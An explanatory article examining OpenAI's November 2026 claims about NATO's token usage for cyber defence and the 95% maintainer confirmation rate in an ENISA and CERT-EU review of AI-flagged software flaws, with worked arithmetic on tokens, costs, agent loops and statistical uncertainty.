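# The 300 billion token and 95% confirmation figures in NATO, EU and OpenAI cyber defence work, November 2026

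## What was reported on 17 November 2026

On 17 November 2026 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, announced that NATO had used up to 300 billion tokens a month of its AI models for cyber defence. It also said that the people responsible for various pieces of software had confirmed 95% of the suspected flaws they assessed, which AI tools had helped to flag. The 95% figure comes from a separate review by two European Union bodies, ENISA and CERT-EU, which used models from several developers. It is not a success rate for NATO's use of OpenAI's models.

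A token is a unit of text, often part of a word, that developers use to measure how much a language model reads and writes. NATO's figure is therefore an amount of text, and the number of flaws NATO found can't be calculated from it. A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use to do harm, unlike an ordinary bug such as a misplaced button. A maintainer is the person or team responsible for a piece of software, who judges reports about it and issues fixes. Commercial products are maintained by the vendor's engineers, while open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, may have only a few volunteers.

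### From OpenAI's post to the headlines

The NATO figure comes only from OpenAI, which wrote in *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* that NATO "has used up to 300 billion raw input and output tokens per month". The figure counts the tokens sent to the models plus the tokens they produced. Dylan Browne, general manager of the NATO agency involved, supplied a statement for the same post. In the passage that the press quoted, he gave no count of his own and said his agency would come to understand its token consumption better as its use grew.

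Maintainers made the judgements behind the 95% figure, ENISA and CERT-EU published it in a joint report of November 2026, OpenAI cited that report in its post, and news outlets took the number from the post. EconoTimes' *OpenAI says NATO uses AI tools to help defend allied networks* (2026) sets out this chain most clearly, attributing the figure to OpenAI and, through OpenAI, to the joint report. EconoTimes also pointed out that the rate covers all the models in the review and that OpenAI gave no separate rate for its own tools. The 95% is therefore not a rate for OpenAI's models specifically or for NATO's use of them.

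Help Net Security, a news site for security professionals, carried both figures the same morning. Its headline, *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (Zorz, 2026), kept OpenAI's "up to" but changed "has used" to "hits". OpenAI's wording means that use reached about 300 billion tokens in the busiest month and may have been far lower in other months. "Hits" still suggests a peak. The summary line, which search engines and link previews can show under the headline, has "uses" instead, which makes a past maximum sound like an ongoing rate.

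The summary line continues, "and maintainers confirmed 95% of AI-flagged issues they assessed". This is accurate, and Zorz kept the important qualifier "they assessed". But the line doesn't mention ENISA or CERT-EU, and it names OpenAI only as the brand of the tokens, so NATO is the only organisation to which readers could attribute the 95%. The body of the article clears this up. There Zorz went back to "has used up to" and gave the EU review its own paragraph, with its 27 software projects and 88 assessed issues. However, Zorz still stated NATO's usage as fact, without telling readers that the number came from OpenAI.

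Other outlets loosened the wording further. The headline printed on the page of Fox and Lion's *NATO uses up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month* (2026) omits "up to", although the page's title and first sentence include it. On the military channel of the portal China.com, *北约获得OpenAI网络安全平台访问权 提升审查与调查效率* (2026) ("NATO gains access to OpenAI's cybersecurity platform") said monthly use "has reached" hundreds of billions of tokens, which gives only an order of magnitude and no maximum. Fox and Lion also relayed a report from the news site The Defiant that the EU reviewers tested source code, the text in which programmers write a program, and not live applications.

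Much of the European coverage focused on an agreement. ABC Nyheter's *Nato samarbeider med OpenAI om datasikkerhet* (2026), a Norwegian report built on news agency copy, left out both figures. It reported that OpenAI would cooperate with NATO under an agreement announced at NATO Edge, a technology conference in the Turkish city of Izmir. RTL Lëtzebuerg's *Dës Technologië stäerken eis Cyber-Resilienz* (2026) also described the cooperation as still to come, and in Italy Sky TG24's *Cybersicurezza, accordo tra OpenAI e NATO* (2026) said the Alliance was about to use the models. OpenAI had described use that had already happened, though EconoTimes noted that it did not specify the period. Anyone who read only these three reports would conclude that NATO was just starting.

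Tucker (2026) led *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* with the access and a November exercise in which NATO operators built and deployed AI agents, programs in which a model carries out a series of steps towards a goal. That may well have been the bigger story for military readers.

### Daybreak and the governments that use it

Browne runs the NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), which provides the Alliance's communications and computer systems. Through the agency, NATO's core institutions can use OpenAI's cybersecurity models when they defend Allied networks. In December, *NATO cyberdefense spending rises tenfold as AI threats grow, official says* (DiMolfetta and Konkel, 2026) reported that the Alliance was using AI to look for weaknesses in its own systems.

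NATO's access comes through Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders. OpenAI vets them because a model that can find flaws for a network's owner can also find them for an intruder. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) describes two levels of access. Daybreak Blue supports common defensive work with the company's mainline models, and Daybreak Red gives approved organisations specialised cyber models for more sensitive and technically demanding work. By 3 September 2026, thousands of people were using the programme at 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces, including security companies, defence organisations and law enforcement bodies. Neither Zorz nor EconoTimes specified which level NATO's institutions have.

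The work must be authorised, and OpenAI's announcements describe it fairly consistently as reviewing software, investigating suspicious activity, checking whether suspected vulnerabilities are real, and developing and testing fixes. The exercise, Crossed Swords 2026, does not fit that list neatly. The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence held it in Tallinn from 2 to 6 November, and *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (Kovacs, 2026) described it as training in offensive cyber operations. Participants used Daybreak to build and evaluate their agents, with an emphasis on human oversight. This need not contradict the programme's purpose, since defenders rehearse attacks to learn how to stop them, but it does mean that "cyber defence" describes the users and their purpose rather than every task they carry out.

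OpenAI named several governments besides the NATO institutions. Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation uses Daybreak to help defend civilian infrastructure, aiming to find weaknesses and test fixes faster under persistent attack. France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, and national agencies in Germany and Poland have access to OpenAI's cyber models. CERT Polska, the Polish computer emergency response team, used OpenAI models to help find six vulnerabilities in the operating system of a brand of network equipment.

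ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also has access. ENISA (2026) lists among its tasks contributing to EU cyber policy, certifying the security of digital products and services, and cooperating with member states. The agency used OpenAI models to identify four vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions run, all of which now have published fixes. CERT-EU has a narrower role as the cybersecurity service for the EU's own institutions, bodies and agencies. Its earlier *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* calls the recent developments "an inflection point" and says the service was already changing its work in response. ENISA has also obtained Mythos 5, a restricted model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, but not the newer Mythos 5.1, according to a European Commission spokesperson cited by the technology site Techzine.

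OpenAI had a commercial reason to publish this. It sells access to its models, and having a large military alliance as a customer helps it attract others. Techzine's *After Pentagon deal OpenAI sets its sights on NATO* reported in March 2026 that the company was considering a deal to put its AI on NATO's unclassified networks, which would be broader than Daybreak. In September OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised Daybreak access, training and support, beginning in the United States, and organisations that come to rely on a subsidised tool may later pay for it. InternetUA's *НАТО залучає OpenAI та Microsoft на тлі кіберзагроз* (2026) reports that the Alliance's annual spending on cyber defence is rising from tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, and lists Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and ESET beside OpenAI among its partners. Browne's statement suggests that NCIA was still comparing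 products, since he expected the usage data to help it "evaluate competing solutions and make informed procurement decisions". None of this makes the figures wrong, but it helps to explain why a post about cyber defence would include a usage figure, since usage is what OpenAI sells.

### From a flag to an installed fix

An AI model does not make anyone safer just by flagging a flaw. For example, an analyst at a national cyber agency might give a model the source code of a small open-source component that reads calendar invitations and is part of a ministry's e-mail program. The model would consume tokens as it read the code, and might report that a malformed invitation could let a stranger interfere with the program. The agency would then have a potential issue, meaning a suspected flaw that nobody has assessed.

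The analyst now has to check it. Another part of the program may already block such invitations, or someone may have reported the same flaw last year. These checks can remove most of what a model produces. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft started with thousands of raw AI findings and ended with 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. A confirmation rate calculated from those 99 reports would not reflect the thousands of raw findings.

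If the analyst still suspects a flaw, they report it privately to the maintainer. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, allows a fix to be ready before anyone publishes the details, because early publication would help attackers as much as users. The maintainer then decides whether the flaw is real and whether it is a vulnerability or an ordinary bug. The EU review's 95% is the share of assessed issues that maintainers judged to be real. Maintainers have limited attention for such reports. Otto (2026) found in *Before you file that AI bug report, OpenAI has some advice* that some open-source maintainers have received so many AI-generated reports that they no longer accept them.

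If the maintainer agrees about the calendar flaw, someone has to write a correction and test that it closes the hole without breaking anything else. The maintainer then releases a new version. The flaw will usually also get a CVE, a numbered entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, so that everyone who uses the component can refer to the same problem. The order in which people find out matters a great deal, because the makers of the e-mail program need the corrected component before they can ship their own update. OpenAI has published a plan for this process. According to Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, the plan has five stages drawn from experience with the programming language PHP, and maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

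The ministry remains exposed until somebody there installs the update, which can take longer than all the earlier steps. Zorz (2026), in *EU cyber scores look healthy*, reported an ENISA finding that 45% of the IT service providers surveyed took more than three months to patch critical systems. In the Polish case, attackers were already combining two of the six flaws to take full control of devices they could reach from the internet, so CERT Polska's *Critical vulnerabilities in MikroTik RouterOS are being actively exploited* (2026) urges users to update at once.

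## NATO's use of up to 300 billion tokens a month

OpenAI reported that NATO uses up to 300 billion tokens a month "as part of this work", referring to its work with NCIA to give NATO's core institutions access to cybersecurity models. The figure therefore probably excludes office use, such as NATO staff drafting memos with ChatGPT. Office use could also become large under a deal like the one OpenAI was considering in March for NATO's unclassified networks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had first given the impression that the deal would cover all of NATO's systems, but a spokesperson then said he had misspoken, according to Techzine. OpenAI's sentence about tokens doesn't mention any such deal.

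"Up to" gives a maximum and no average. If NATO had used 300 billion tokens in October and 20 billion in each of the previous five months, it would have used 400 billion in half a year, or about 67 billion a month. If it had used 300 billion every month, the total would be 1.8 trillion. OpenAI's sentence would be true in both cases. The post also refers to NATO's "early use" of the tools, so there may be only a few months to average over, and the month with the highest use may be the latest one.

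OpenAI's sentence doesn't define "raw". It most likely means a gross count, which includes a token every time it is sent to a model, even if the model has just processed the same text. Providers usually charge less for repeated input that is "cached", meaning that they have saved their earlier work on it. "Raw" could also mean that OpenAI added up tokens from large and small models without adjusting for price. The count probably includes reasoning tokens, the working that a model writes before it answers and that users mostly don't see, because OpenAI bills developers for those as output.

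EconoTimes pointed out the missing time period, but neither it nor Zorz reported how many people used the models, how the tokens divided between input and output, or how much of the input was cached. It is also unclear which models were used. Fox and Lion's *NATO uses 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month for cyber defence* (2026) attributes all the tokens to OpenAI's cybersecurity models, but OpenAI's sentence doesn't name a model, and one of Daybreak's two levels of access runs on the company's mainline models.

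### Daily volume and possible cost

Over a 30-day month, 300 billion tokens is 10 billion a day, or about 116,000 a second. An English token averages roughly three-quarters of a word, so the total equals about 225 billion words, or more than two million long books. Much of NATO's input was presumably code and machine records, which split into tokens less neatly than prose, so the comparison gives only a sense of scale.

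At an illustrative average of $1 per million tokens, the busiest month would have cost $300,000, and at $10 it would have cost $3 million. The true average depends on the mix of tokens, because developers charge more for output than for input, and much less for cached input. OpenAI's prices vary by model. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, it charged $1.25 per million tokens of new input, for example, 12.5 cents per million of cached input and $10 per million of output. The table applies those prices to three hypothetical splits of NATO's total among the three kinds of token.

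| Make-up of 300 billion tokens | Cost at GPT-5's 2025 list prices |
|---|---|
| 95% new input, 5% output | about $506,000 |
| 95% input, nine-tenths of it cached, 5% output | about $218,000 |
| 50% new input, 50% output | about $1.69 million |

In the second row, output makes up 5% of the tokens but more than two-thirds of the cost. Knowing the split between input and output would therefore help more in estimating NATO's costs than knowing the total more exactly.

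These round-number estimates may differ from NATO's actual bill, because the models it used in 2026 may have quite different list prices and NATO may have negotiated a discount or received subsidised access. Even the higher estimate, $3 million a month, is plausible for an organisation of this size. It would come to $36 million a year, a noticeable part of a cyber defence budget that now runs to hundreds of millions of dollars. The lower estimate, $300,000 a month, would come to $3.6 million a year, which a budget that size could absorb fairly easily.

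### Why agents use so many tokens

Reading software alone doesn't easily add up to 300 billion tokens. A program of a million lines, at about ten tokens a line, comes to 10 million tokens. NATO could have reached 300 billion in a month by putting 30,000 programs of that size through a model once each, or one program 30,000 times, but neither seems likely.

Agents are a more likely explanation. An agent works in a loop. The model reads the task and chooses an action, such as opening a file. The software around the model carries out the action and adds the result to a record of the job. Then the model reads the record and chooses the next action. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so in the simplest design the software sends the whole record back at every step.

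Suppose a job takes 50 steps and each step adds 4,000 tokens to the record. The model reads 4,000 tokens at the first step, 8,000 at the second and 200,000 at the last. The total is

4,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 4,000 × 1,275 = 5.1 million input tokens.

The finished record holds only 200,000 tokens of distinct text, so the model processed each one 25.5 times on average. These numbers are illustrative and do not describe NATO's agents, but the effect is general. When every step adds the same amount of text, a job of *n* steps submits each token (*n* + 1)/2 times on average. Doubling the length to 100 steps would roughly quadruple the total, to 20.2 million tokens.

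An agent's design can greatly change the number of tokens it uses for the same work. If an engineer split the 50-step job into two 25-step jobs, each starting with an empty record, the model would read 2.6 million tokens instead of 5.1 million. Many agents also summarise or drop old parts of the record. A badly designed agent that repeats itself will use more tokens than a good one and may find less.

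Caching reduces the cost of repeated input but wouldn't reduce a gross token count, so a large count can come with a fairly modest bill. In the 50-step example, 4.9 million of the 5.1 million input tokens are repeats. At GPT-5's 2025 prices, the input would cost about $6.38 without caching and about 86 cents if the provider had cached every repeated token.

If NATO had spent all 300 billion tokens in its busiest month on 50-step jobs like this one, it would have run about 59,000 of them, or nearly 2,000 a day, with about 12 billion tokens of distinct text. A hundred analysts could run 2,000 jobs a day by starting 20 each. A smaller team could run as many with a system that starts a job whenever a network alarm goes off. The 300 billion figure is therefore weak evidence of how many people at NATO use the models.

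Vulnerability searches may not account for most of the tokens. Daybreak also supports investigations of suspicious activity, and an analyst may need to go through logs, the records computers keep of log-ins, connections and other events. If a log entry takes 50 tokens, 10 billion tokens a day would cover 200 million entries, and a large network can produce more than that in a day. Such an investigation can be worth doing even if it finds no software flaw, for example because it shows that a suspicious log-in came from an employee on holiday.

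### Other published volumes

For a single customer, 300 billion tokens in a month is heavy use, at least by the standards of late 2025. At its developer conference that October, OpenAI honoured customers that had passed 10 billion, 100 billion or 1 trillion tokens in total. NATO would pass those marks in one, ten and 100 days if it kept up its peak monthly rate. Agents have become much more common since then, so the same volume may now be fairly ordinary for a large organisation.

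NATO's usage is tiny compared with the total for a whole AI service. Altman said at the same conference that OpenAI was processing more than 6 billion tokens a minute for developers who connect their own software to its models. At that rate, OpenAI would process NATO's busiest month of tokens in about 50 minutes. Google reported later that October that it was processing more than 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month across its products, more than 4,000 times NATO's 300 billion.

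Altman's total covered developers' traffic but not ChatGPT conversations, while Google's included both consumer products and business customers. Neither company explained how it treated cached input. Even a tenfold error would leave NATO with a very small share of either total. Both services have also had a year to grow, so NATO's share of today's traffic is probably even smaller.

### Browne's plans for the usage data

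Dylan Browne's statement for OpenAI's post was about cost. He expects growing use to teach NCIA about "the underlying economics of AI models" and to help it control its spending and choose between products. He puts all of this in the future tense, which suggests that in November NCIA knew roughly how much it was using but had not yet worked out what it was getting in return.

NCIA couldn't compare products fairly on token counts alone. Developers divide text into tokens differently, so the same file can produce noticeably different counts on two companies' models. A model with a low price per token may also need more steps to finish a job. NCIA would have to give the products the same tasks and measure the cost of each completed task, including the time staff spent checking the results. A model with low token costs could still be expensive if analysts had to check many false alarms.

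On 17 November NCIA opened the NATO Edge conference, where Browne urged the Alliance to adopt technology faster so that it has what it needs before a conflict begins. According to EconoTimes' *NATO Agency Chief Urges Faster Military Technology Adoption* (2026), he said that NATO's leaders had agreed to adopt advanced AI models and to set up a "transatlantic warfighting cloud", a shared digital environment linking command centres with aircraft, ships and submarines. He also said NCIA planned to offer €2.7 billion of business over the next two years and invited suppliers from all 32 member states to compete for it. That sum covers AI, cybersecurity, cloud services, command systems and space, but EconoTimes gave no separate amount for AI.

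The leaders have already decided to adopt such models, so NCIA's usage data will probably affect which ones NATO buys, and how many, more than whether it buys any. The data could still save a good deal of money, because an agency that finds that most of its tokens are repeated input can redesign its agents or insist on a better price for caching.

### AI agents at Crossed Swords 2026

The clearest public description of NATO-affiliated staff using Daybreak comes from Crossed Swords, the exercise in Tallinn from 2 to 6 November. In a new part of the training, participants deployed AI agents they had built and worked alongside them.

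Crossed Swords trains both military commanders who manage "offensive and defensive cyberspace capabilities" and the technical specialists who carry out the operations, according to *Exercise Crossed Swords*, slides by Dall and Hladky, the director and deputy director of the 2025 edition. The exercise also connects that work with operations on land, at sea and in the air. About 240 people from 40 nations took part in 2025, and the slides' subtitle refers to "AI Integration & Experimentation", so the organisers were already interested in AI before Daybreak arrived. The 2026 edition was slightly larger, with more than 250 participants from over 40 countries, according to Teige (2026) in *AI Enters NATO's Cyber Drill*. Kovacs described the training as combining cyber operations with "kinetic" ones, the military term for physical force.

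Human oversight matters in this setting. Someone who asks an agent to review source code can read its report before acting on it. During an operation, however, an agent may act on a network while the commander is still deciding what to do next, and a mistake could disrupt a system that other units depend on. An exercise lets participants find out how much an agent should do before it needs approval, and what information a person needs to refuse in time.

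Teige and Kovacs both published on 3 November, the second day of Crossed Swords, which was too early for results. The accounts that EconoTimes and Fox and Lion published two weeks later describe what participants did with the agents, but give no scores and don't report how often the agents completed their tasks or a person had to step in. For now, there is evidence that operators practised with Daybreak in the exercise, but not that the agents made them better at their work.

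The exercise may not have contributed to the 300 billion tokens. The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence organised it, while OpenAI's sentence connects the usage figure with NCIA and NATO's core institutions. A contribution is also a little less likely because November was only half over when OpenAI published the post. But a large exercise could add substantially to a monthly total. If each of 250 participants had run 20 of the 50-step jobs described above on each of five days, they would have used 127.5 billion tokens in one week. If OpenAI did include the exercise, the busiest month may reflect training more than the daily defence of NATO's networks.

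### NATO's findings and its CVE role

OpenAI's post gives examples of vulnerabilities that organisations found with its models. Zorz and EconoTimes relayed examples from ENISA and CERT Polska, but none from NATO. DiMolfetta and Konkel reported that the Alliance uses AI to look for weaknesses in its own systems, so it may well have found some. It also has good reason not to disclose them. A list of flaws in military networks would help an attacker until NATO had repaired every one, and perhaps afterwards, because it would show which products NATO runs.

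Some findings may become public through the CVE catalogue. Since August 2026, NCIA has been able to assign CVE numbers to flaws without asking another body, which can save time while the maintainer prepares a fix. The programme that runs the catalogue authorises hundreds of organisations to do this, each within an agreed scope. Most are software vendors, national cyber agencies and security companies. Each published entry identifies the organisation that assigned the number, so outsiders can count NCIA's entries.

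Such a count would still be a poor measure of what NATO's tokens achieved. When NATO staff find a flaw in a commercial product, the vendor often assigns the CVE number, and the entry appears under the vendor's name. NCIA might also number a flaw that a person found without AI. An entry can credit the finder and the tool, but those fields are optional. The catalogue only covers flaws in products that other people can use too, so it would not include an old account that a NATO administrator had left open, even if a model noticed the account and closing it might prevent a serious intrusion.

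Value for money is just as hard to judge from outside. If a month's tokens cost $300,000 and led to ten confirmed vulnerabilities, each would have cost $30,000, excluding analysts' pay. If they led to a thousand, the figure would be $300. OpenAI's sentence is consistent with both results, and with a month in which the agents found nothing. Even a cost per vulnerability would not distinguish a minor fault in a test system from one that exposed a headquarters.

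Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, said that Daybreak gives defenders better tools "to help them find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers can exploit them", according to Fox and Lion. To show that this is happening in its own networks, NATO would need to publish how many flaws it repaired and how quickly. Attacks that never took place are harder to count, but NATO could gather some evidence by recording intrusions that its analysts detected with the models' help and comparing how long detection took with earlier cases. It could also have a friendly team attack its networks before and after a round of AI-assisted repairs.

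## The EU review in which maintainers confirmed 95% of 88 issues

ENISA and CERT-EU have published a count of 88 suspected flaws from 27 software projects and reported that maintainers confirmed 95% of the flaws. NATO has not published equivalent figures. The public account of the joint ENISA and CERT-EU report comes from OpenAI's summary and press articles based on it, so much of the method is unclear, including how many issues the models flagged in total.

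### How the two agencies ran the review

A software project here is a body of code with its own maintainers, such as a small component that other programs use or a whole application. The 88 issues across 27 projects average about 3.3 per project, but they may be unevenly spread, with, for example, 40 in one project and none in several others.

Neither Zorz nor Fox and Lion reported which projects the agencies picked, or how. The agencies may have started with software that EU institutions depend on, like the software in which ENISA found its four vulnerabilities. They could also have looked for maintainers willing to take part, or for code that nobody had examined closely. The choice would affect the confirmation rate, which depends on how many flaws the code has as well as on how good the tools are.

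The share of a tool's flags that are real depends partly on how many flaws the program has. For example, a tool that checks 10,000 places in a program might flag 90% of the flawed places and wrongly flag 0.5% of the sound ones. In a neglected program with 500 flawed places, it would flag 450 real flaws and about 48 false ones, so 90% of its flags would be real. In a well-audited program with 50 flawed places, the same tool would flag 45 real flaws and about 50 false ones, and the share would fall to 47%. The 95% figure is therefore not a reliable guide to results on other software without knowing how that software compares with these 27 projects.

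Besides the models, the reviewers used tools such as the security plug-in for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A diagram on the web page for OpenAI's *Daybreak* shows Codex connecting code, tools, tests and human review, with Codex Security handling investigation, validation, repair and reporting. If the plug-in works the same way, it may have removed some false alarms before a person saw them, and even the number of "flagged" issues would depend on when someone counted them. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI open-sources Codex Security, but gates the scanner* that OpenAI had published the code of a command-line tool for Codex Security in July but still restricted access to the scanner. Anyone who wanted to repeat the EU review might therefore need OpenAI's approval.

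OpenAI is the only developer that Zorz and Fox and Lion named. In October, *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that EU agencies were evaluating Chinese models on secure infrastructure. An agency can download an open-weight model and use it to examine sensitive code on its own machines, without sending the code to a foreign company. That would be a good reason to include such models in the EU review, but there is no public sign that ENISA and CERT-EU did.

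The Defiant reports that the reviewers tested only source code, which fits the rest of the account because Codex Security works on code. If so, a confirmed issue would not necessarily affect every institution that uses the software. A maintainer could properly confirm a weakness in an optional feature, but it would do no harm to an institution that has switched the feature off. The review would also miss mistakes made during installation, such as an administrator leaving a default password in place.

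### Eighty-four of 88

A 95% confirmation rate means that maintainers confirmed 84 of the 88 issues, or 95.45%. Confirming 83 would give 94.32% and 85 would give 96.59%, neither of which becomes 95% by rounding to the nearest whole number or dropping the decimals. The four unconfirmed issues may not all have been false alarms, because a maintainer might have wanted more evidence or said that the program was meant to behave that way.

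With only 88 cases, chance alone could have moved the rate by several points. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in a stated share of repeated samples. That share is usually 95%, a convention that has nothing to do with the 95% in the review. The Wilson interval works well for proportions close to 100%. If *p* is the observed proportion, *n* the number of cases and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two limits are

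[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For 84 of 88, the limits are 88.9% and 98.2%. The simpler textbook formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives 91.1% to 99.8%. This range is too high because the formula doesn't account for how lopsided the uncertainty becomes when a rate is near 100%.

The Wilson interval would be a fair guide to AI-assisted findings in general if the 88 issues were independent and representative. Issues from the same project may well not be independent, because one programmer's habit can produce the same mistake in five places, and a maintainer who accepts the first report will probably accept the other four.

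A standard correction for this divides the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the average number of issues per project and *ρ* measures how similar verdicts within a project are, from 0 (no more alike than chance) to 1 (identical). With *m* = 3.26 and *ρ* = 0.3, a value chosen only for illustration, the 88 issues carry about as much information as 52 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 86% to 99%. It would widen further if a few projects accounted for a large share of the issues. For example, if one lenient maintainer had confirmed all 40 issues in a single project, the rate for the other 26 projects would be 44 of 48, or 92%.

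The bigger problem is that the 88 issues may not be representative, and no formula can correct for that without information about how the agencies chose the projects and issues. A biased sample of 88,000 issues would still give the wrong percentage, with a very narrow interval around it.

The overall rate is also weak evidence about any one developer's models. If OpenAI's models had produced 44 of the 88 issues and maintainers had confirmed every one, their rate would be 100%. It would be only 60% if they had produced ten issues, including all four unconfirmed ones, yet the overall rate would still be 95%. Separate rates for each developer would be hard to compare unless every model had examined the same projects, and two models may have flagged some of the same issues.

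### The issues that maintainers did not assess

The 95% covers only issues that reached a maintainer and received a verdict. The agencies' staff may have discarded findings that looked wrong before maintainers saw them, and other findings may still have been waiting for an answer when the report came out. Neither Zorz nor Fox and Lion gives a figure for either group.

Suppose, for illustration, that the models had flagged 200 issues and maintainers had assessed 88 of them. The share of real issues could then range from 42% (84 of 200), if none of the 112 unassessed issues were real, to 98% (196 of 200), if all of them were. The table repeats the calculation for other totals, assuming that the maintainers' verdicts were correct.

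| Hypothetical number flagged | Never assessed | Lowest possible share real | Highest possible share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 | 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 200 | 112 | 42% | 98% |
| 500 | 412 | 17% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 912 | 8% | more than 99% |

The share would probably be between these extremes and below 95%, because reviewers tend to send the findings they are surest of, and maintainers can settle a clear report faster than a confusing one. Wolf and Cochran's pilot, with thousands of raw findings behind 99 reports, would belong below the last row of the table. But the bias could also run the other way. If the agencies had been waiting for replies on the most complicated and serious flaws, the unassessed findings might be just as good as the assessed ones.

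CERT-EU's earlier post on vulnerability discovery includes a case in which the choice of denominator matters a great deal. In the first half of 2025, XBOW, an automated system for testing applications, took first place on the US leaderboard of HackerOne, a platform through which organisations pay for reports of flaws. According to CERT-EU, XBOW had submitted nearly 1,060 reports, and organisations had confirmed and resolved 130 of them, or about 12%. The other 930 were not necessarily false, since some could have been duplicates of earlier reports, awaiting a decision, or accepted but not yet fixed. A rate based only on reports with a verdict, like the one ENISA and CERT-EU published, would probably be higher.

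The rate that matters to maintainers is the one among the reports they receive, however many findings the agencies discarded first. Suppose a maintainer needs four hours to judge a report. At the EU review's rate, 88 reports would take 352 hours, with only 16 of those hours spent on unconfirmed issues. If only 12% of reports were real, maintainers would need 2,800 hours to read 700 reports and find the same 84 issues. A high rate after careful filtering is therefore a real achievement, but part of the credit may belong to the people who did the filtering. Any estimate of the review's cost should also include their hours.

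### What "confirmed" could mean

Zorz wrote that maintainers confirmed the issues "as real", and Fox and Lion wrote "as genuine". Either phrase could cover ordinary bugs as well as vulnerabilities. The difference matters for curl, a widely used program for transferring data over networks. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), the slides from an October talk by curl's lead developer, gives one rate for reports confirmed as vulnerabilities and another for reports that were either a vulnerability or a bug. Stenberg called AI "great at finding bugs" but "still weak at understanding security context".

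As a hypothetical example, if the EU's maintainers had judged 44 of the 88 issues to be vulnerabilities and 40 to be ordinary bugs, 95% would have been real issues but only 50% would have been vulnerabilities. Fixing ordinary bugs is still worthwhile, because a crash that no attacker can trigger still annoys users, and some bugs turn out to be vulnerabilities when someone looks at them again.

The severity of the issues is also unclear. Security teams often score vulnerabilities from 0 to 10 with a common system based on factors such as whether an attacker needs a password and how much damage would follow. Eighty-four issues with scores around 3 would be much less urgent than ten with scores above 9. CERT-EU warned in its earlier post that models can "mischaracterise severity", so a model's own estimate would not settle the question.

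A maintainer can see that code is wrong and fix it without finding out whether an attacker could have exploited it. This is often sensible, because proving that an attack works can take much longer than writing the fix. The 84 confirmations are therefore good evidence of mistakes in the code, but weaker evidence that anyone using the software was in danger.

### Confirmation rate and recall

Recall is the share of all the real flaws in the code that a search finds. Measuring it would require a complete list of those flaws, which nobody has for ordinary software. A confirmation rate is much easier to measure because it only requires counting how many of the assessed issues are real.

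If the 27 projects contained 100 flaws and each confirmed issue was a different one, the review found 84% of them. If the projects contained 2,000, it found about 4%. The confirmation rate would be 95% in both cases. Reviewers can also raise one measure at the expense of the other. A team that reported only the finding it was most certain of would probably have a confirmation rate of 100% and almost no recall. A team that reported every line of code as suspicious would catch every flaw but give the maintainers an unmanageable number of false reports.

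Developers can measure recall on code whose flaws they already know. According to CERT-EU, OpenAI's agent Aardvark, which ran on GPT-5 and later became Codex Security, achieved 92% recall on test repositories (collections of code) seeded with known vulnerabilities. The result is encouraging because the EU reviewers used a related tool, but it may not hold for their 27 projects. Such a test can include only flaws that somebody already understands, whereas the flaws left in mature software have often survived years of human review and automated checks.

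The reviewers could have made a rough estimate of recall from the overlap between their models. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking the fish in one catch, releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose one model found 50 real flaws and a second found 40, with 20 in common. The second model then found 40% of the flaws that the first had found. If it also found 40% of all the flaws, there would be 100 in total. Together the two models found 70 different flaws, so their joint recall would be about 70%.

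This estimate assumes that the two models find flaws independently. Models trained on much the same public code probably notice the same easy flaws and miss the same difficult ones. Their finds would then overlap more than they would by chance, so the estimate would understate the total number of flaws and overstate recall. Even so, it would be a better guide to how well the 27 projects are protected than a more precise confirmation rate.

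An institution that runs the software may care more about missed flaws than about false alarms. A false alarm takes a maintainer some hours to check, but a missed flaw stays in the program, and an attacker needs only one that works. In a paper on frontier AI published in July, ENISA (2026) expected that open-weight models might match the leading models within 9 to 12 months. Criminals could then search the same code for flaws the reviewers had missed, and they wouldn't have to ask any company for access.

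### The maintainers' judgement and the agencies' interests

The best reason to take the 95% seriously is that maintainers made the judgement. They know what their code is supposed to do and how its parts depend on each other. They also have little reason to be generous, since every issue they confirm gives them more work. Unlike a company that sells a scanning tool, a volunteer maintainer generally does not benefit when people believe the findings.

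A CVE catalogue entry would have been weaker evidence than a maintainer's confirmation. Constantin (2026), in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*, reported that the security company JFrog examined 55 CVEs from one GitHub repository and found that AI had invented 54 of them. The invented flaws still reached the US government's official vulnerability database. A maintainer who knew the software would probably have rejected most of them quickly.

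Maintainers make mistakes. A busy volunteer might accept a harmless suggestion because making the change is quicker than arguing, which would raise the confirmation rate, and a company might deny an embarrassing flaw, which would lower it. Only four issues were unconfirmed, so a few such cases could noticeably change the result. If maintainers had wrongly confirmed six of the 84, the rate would fall to 78 of 88, or 89%.

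The result is also more credible because the two public bodies that ran the review don't sell AI models. They still had a stake in the outcome. CERT-EU had already urged defenders to adopt AI quickly, and good results strengthen an agency's case for access to restricted models. But the agencies also had a reason to be careful, because they need maintainers to keep reading their reports. A batch of false alarms would reduce the goodwill they may need when they find something urgent.

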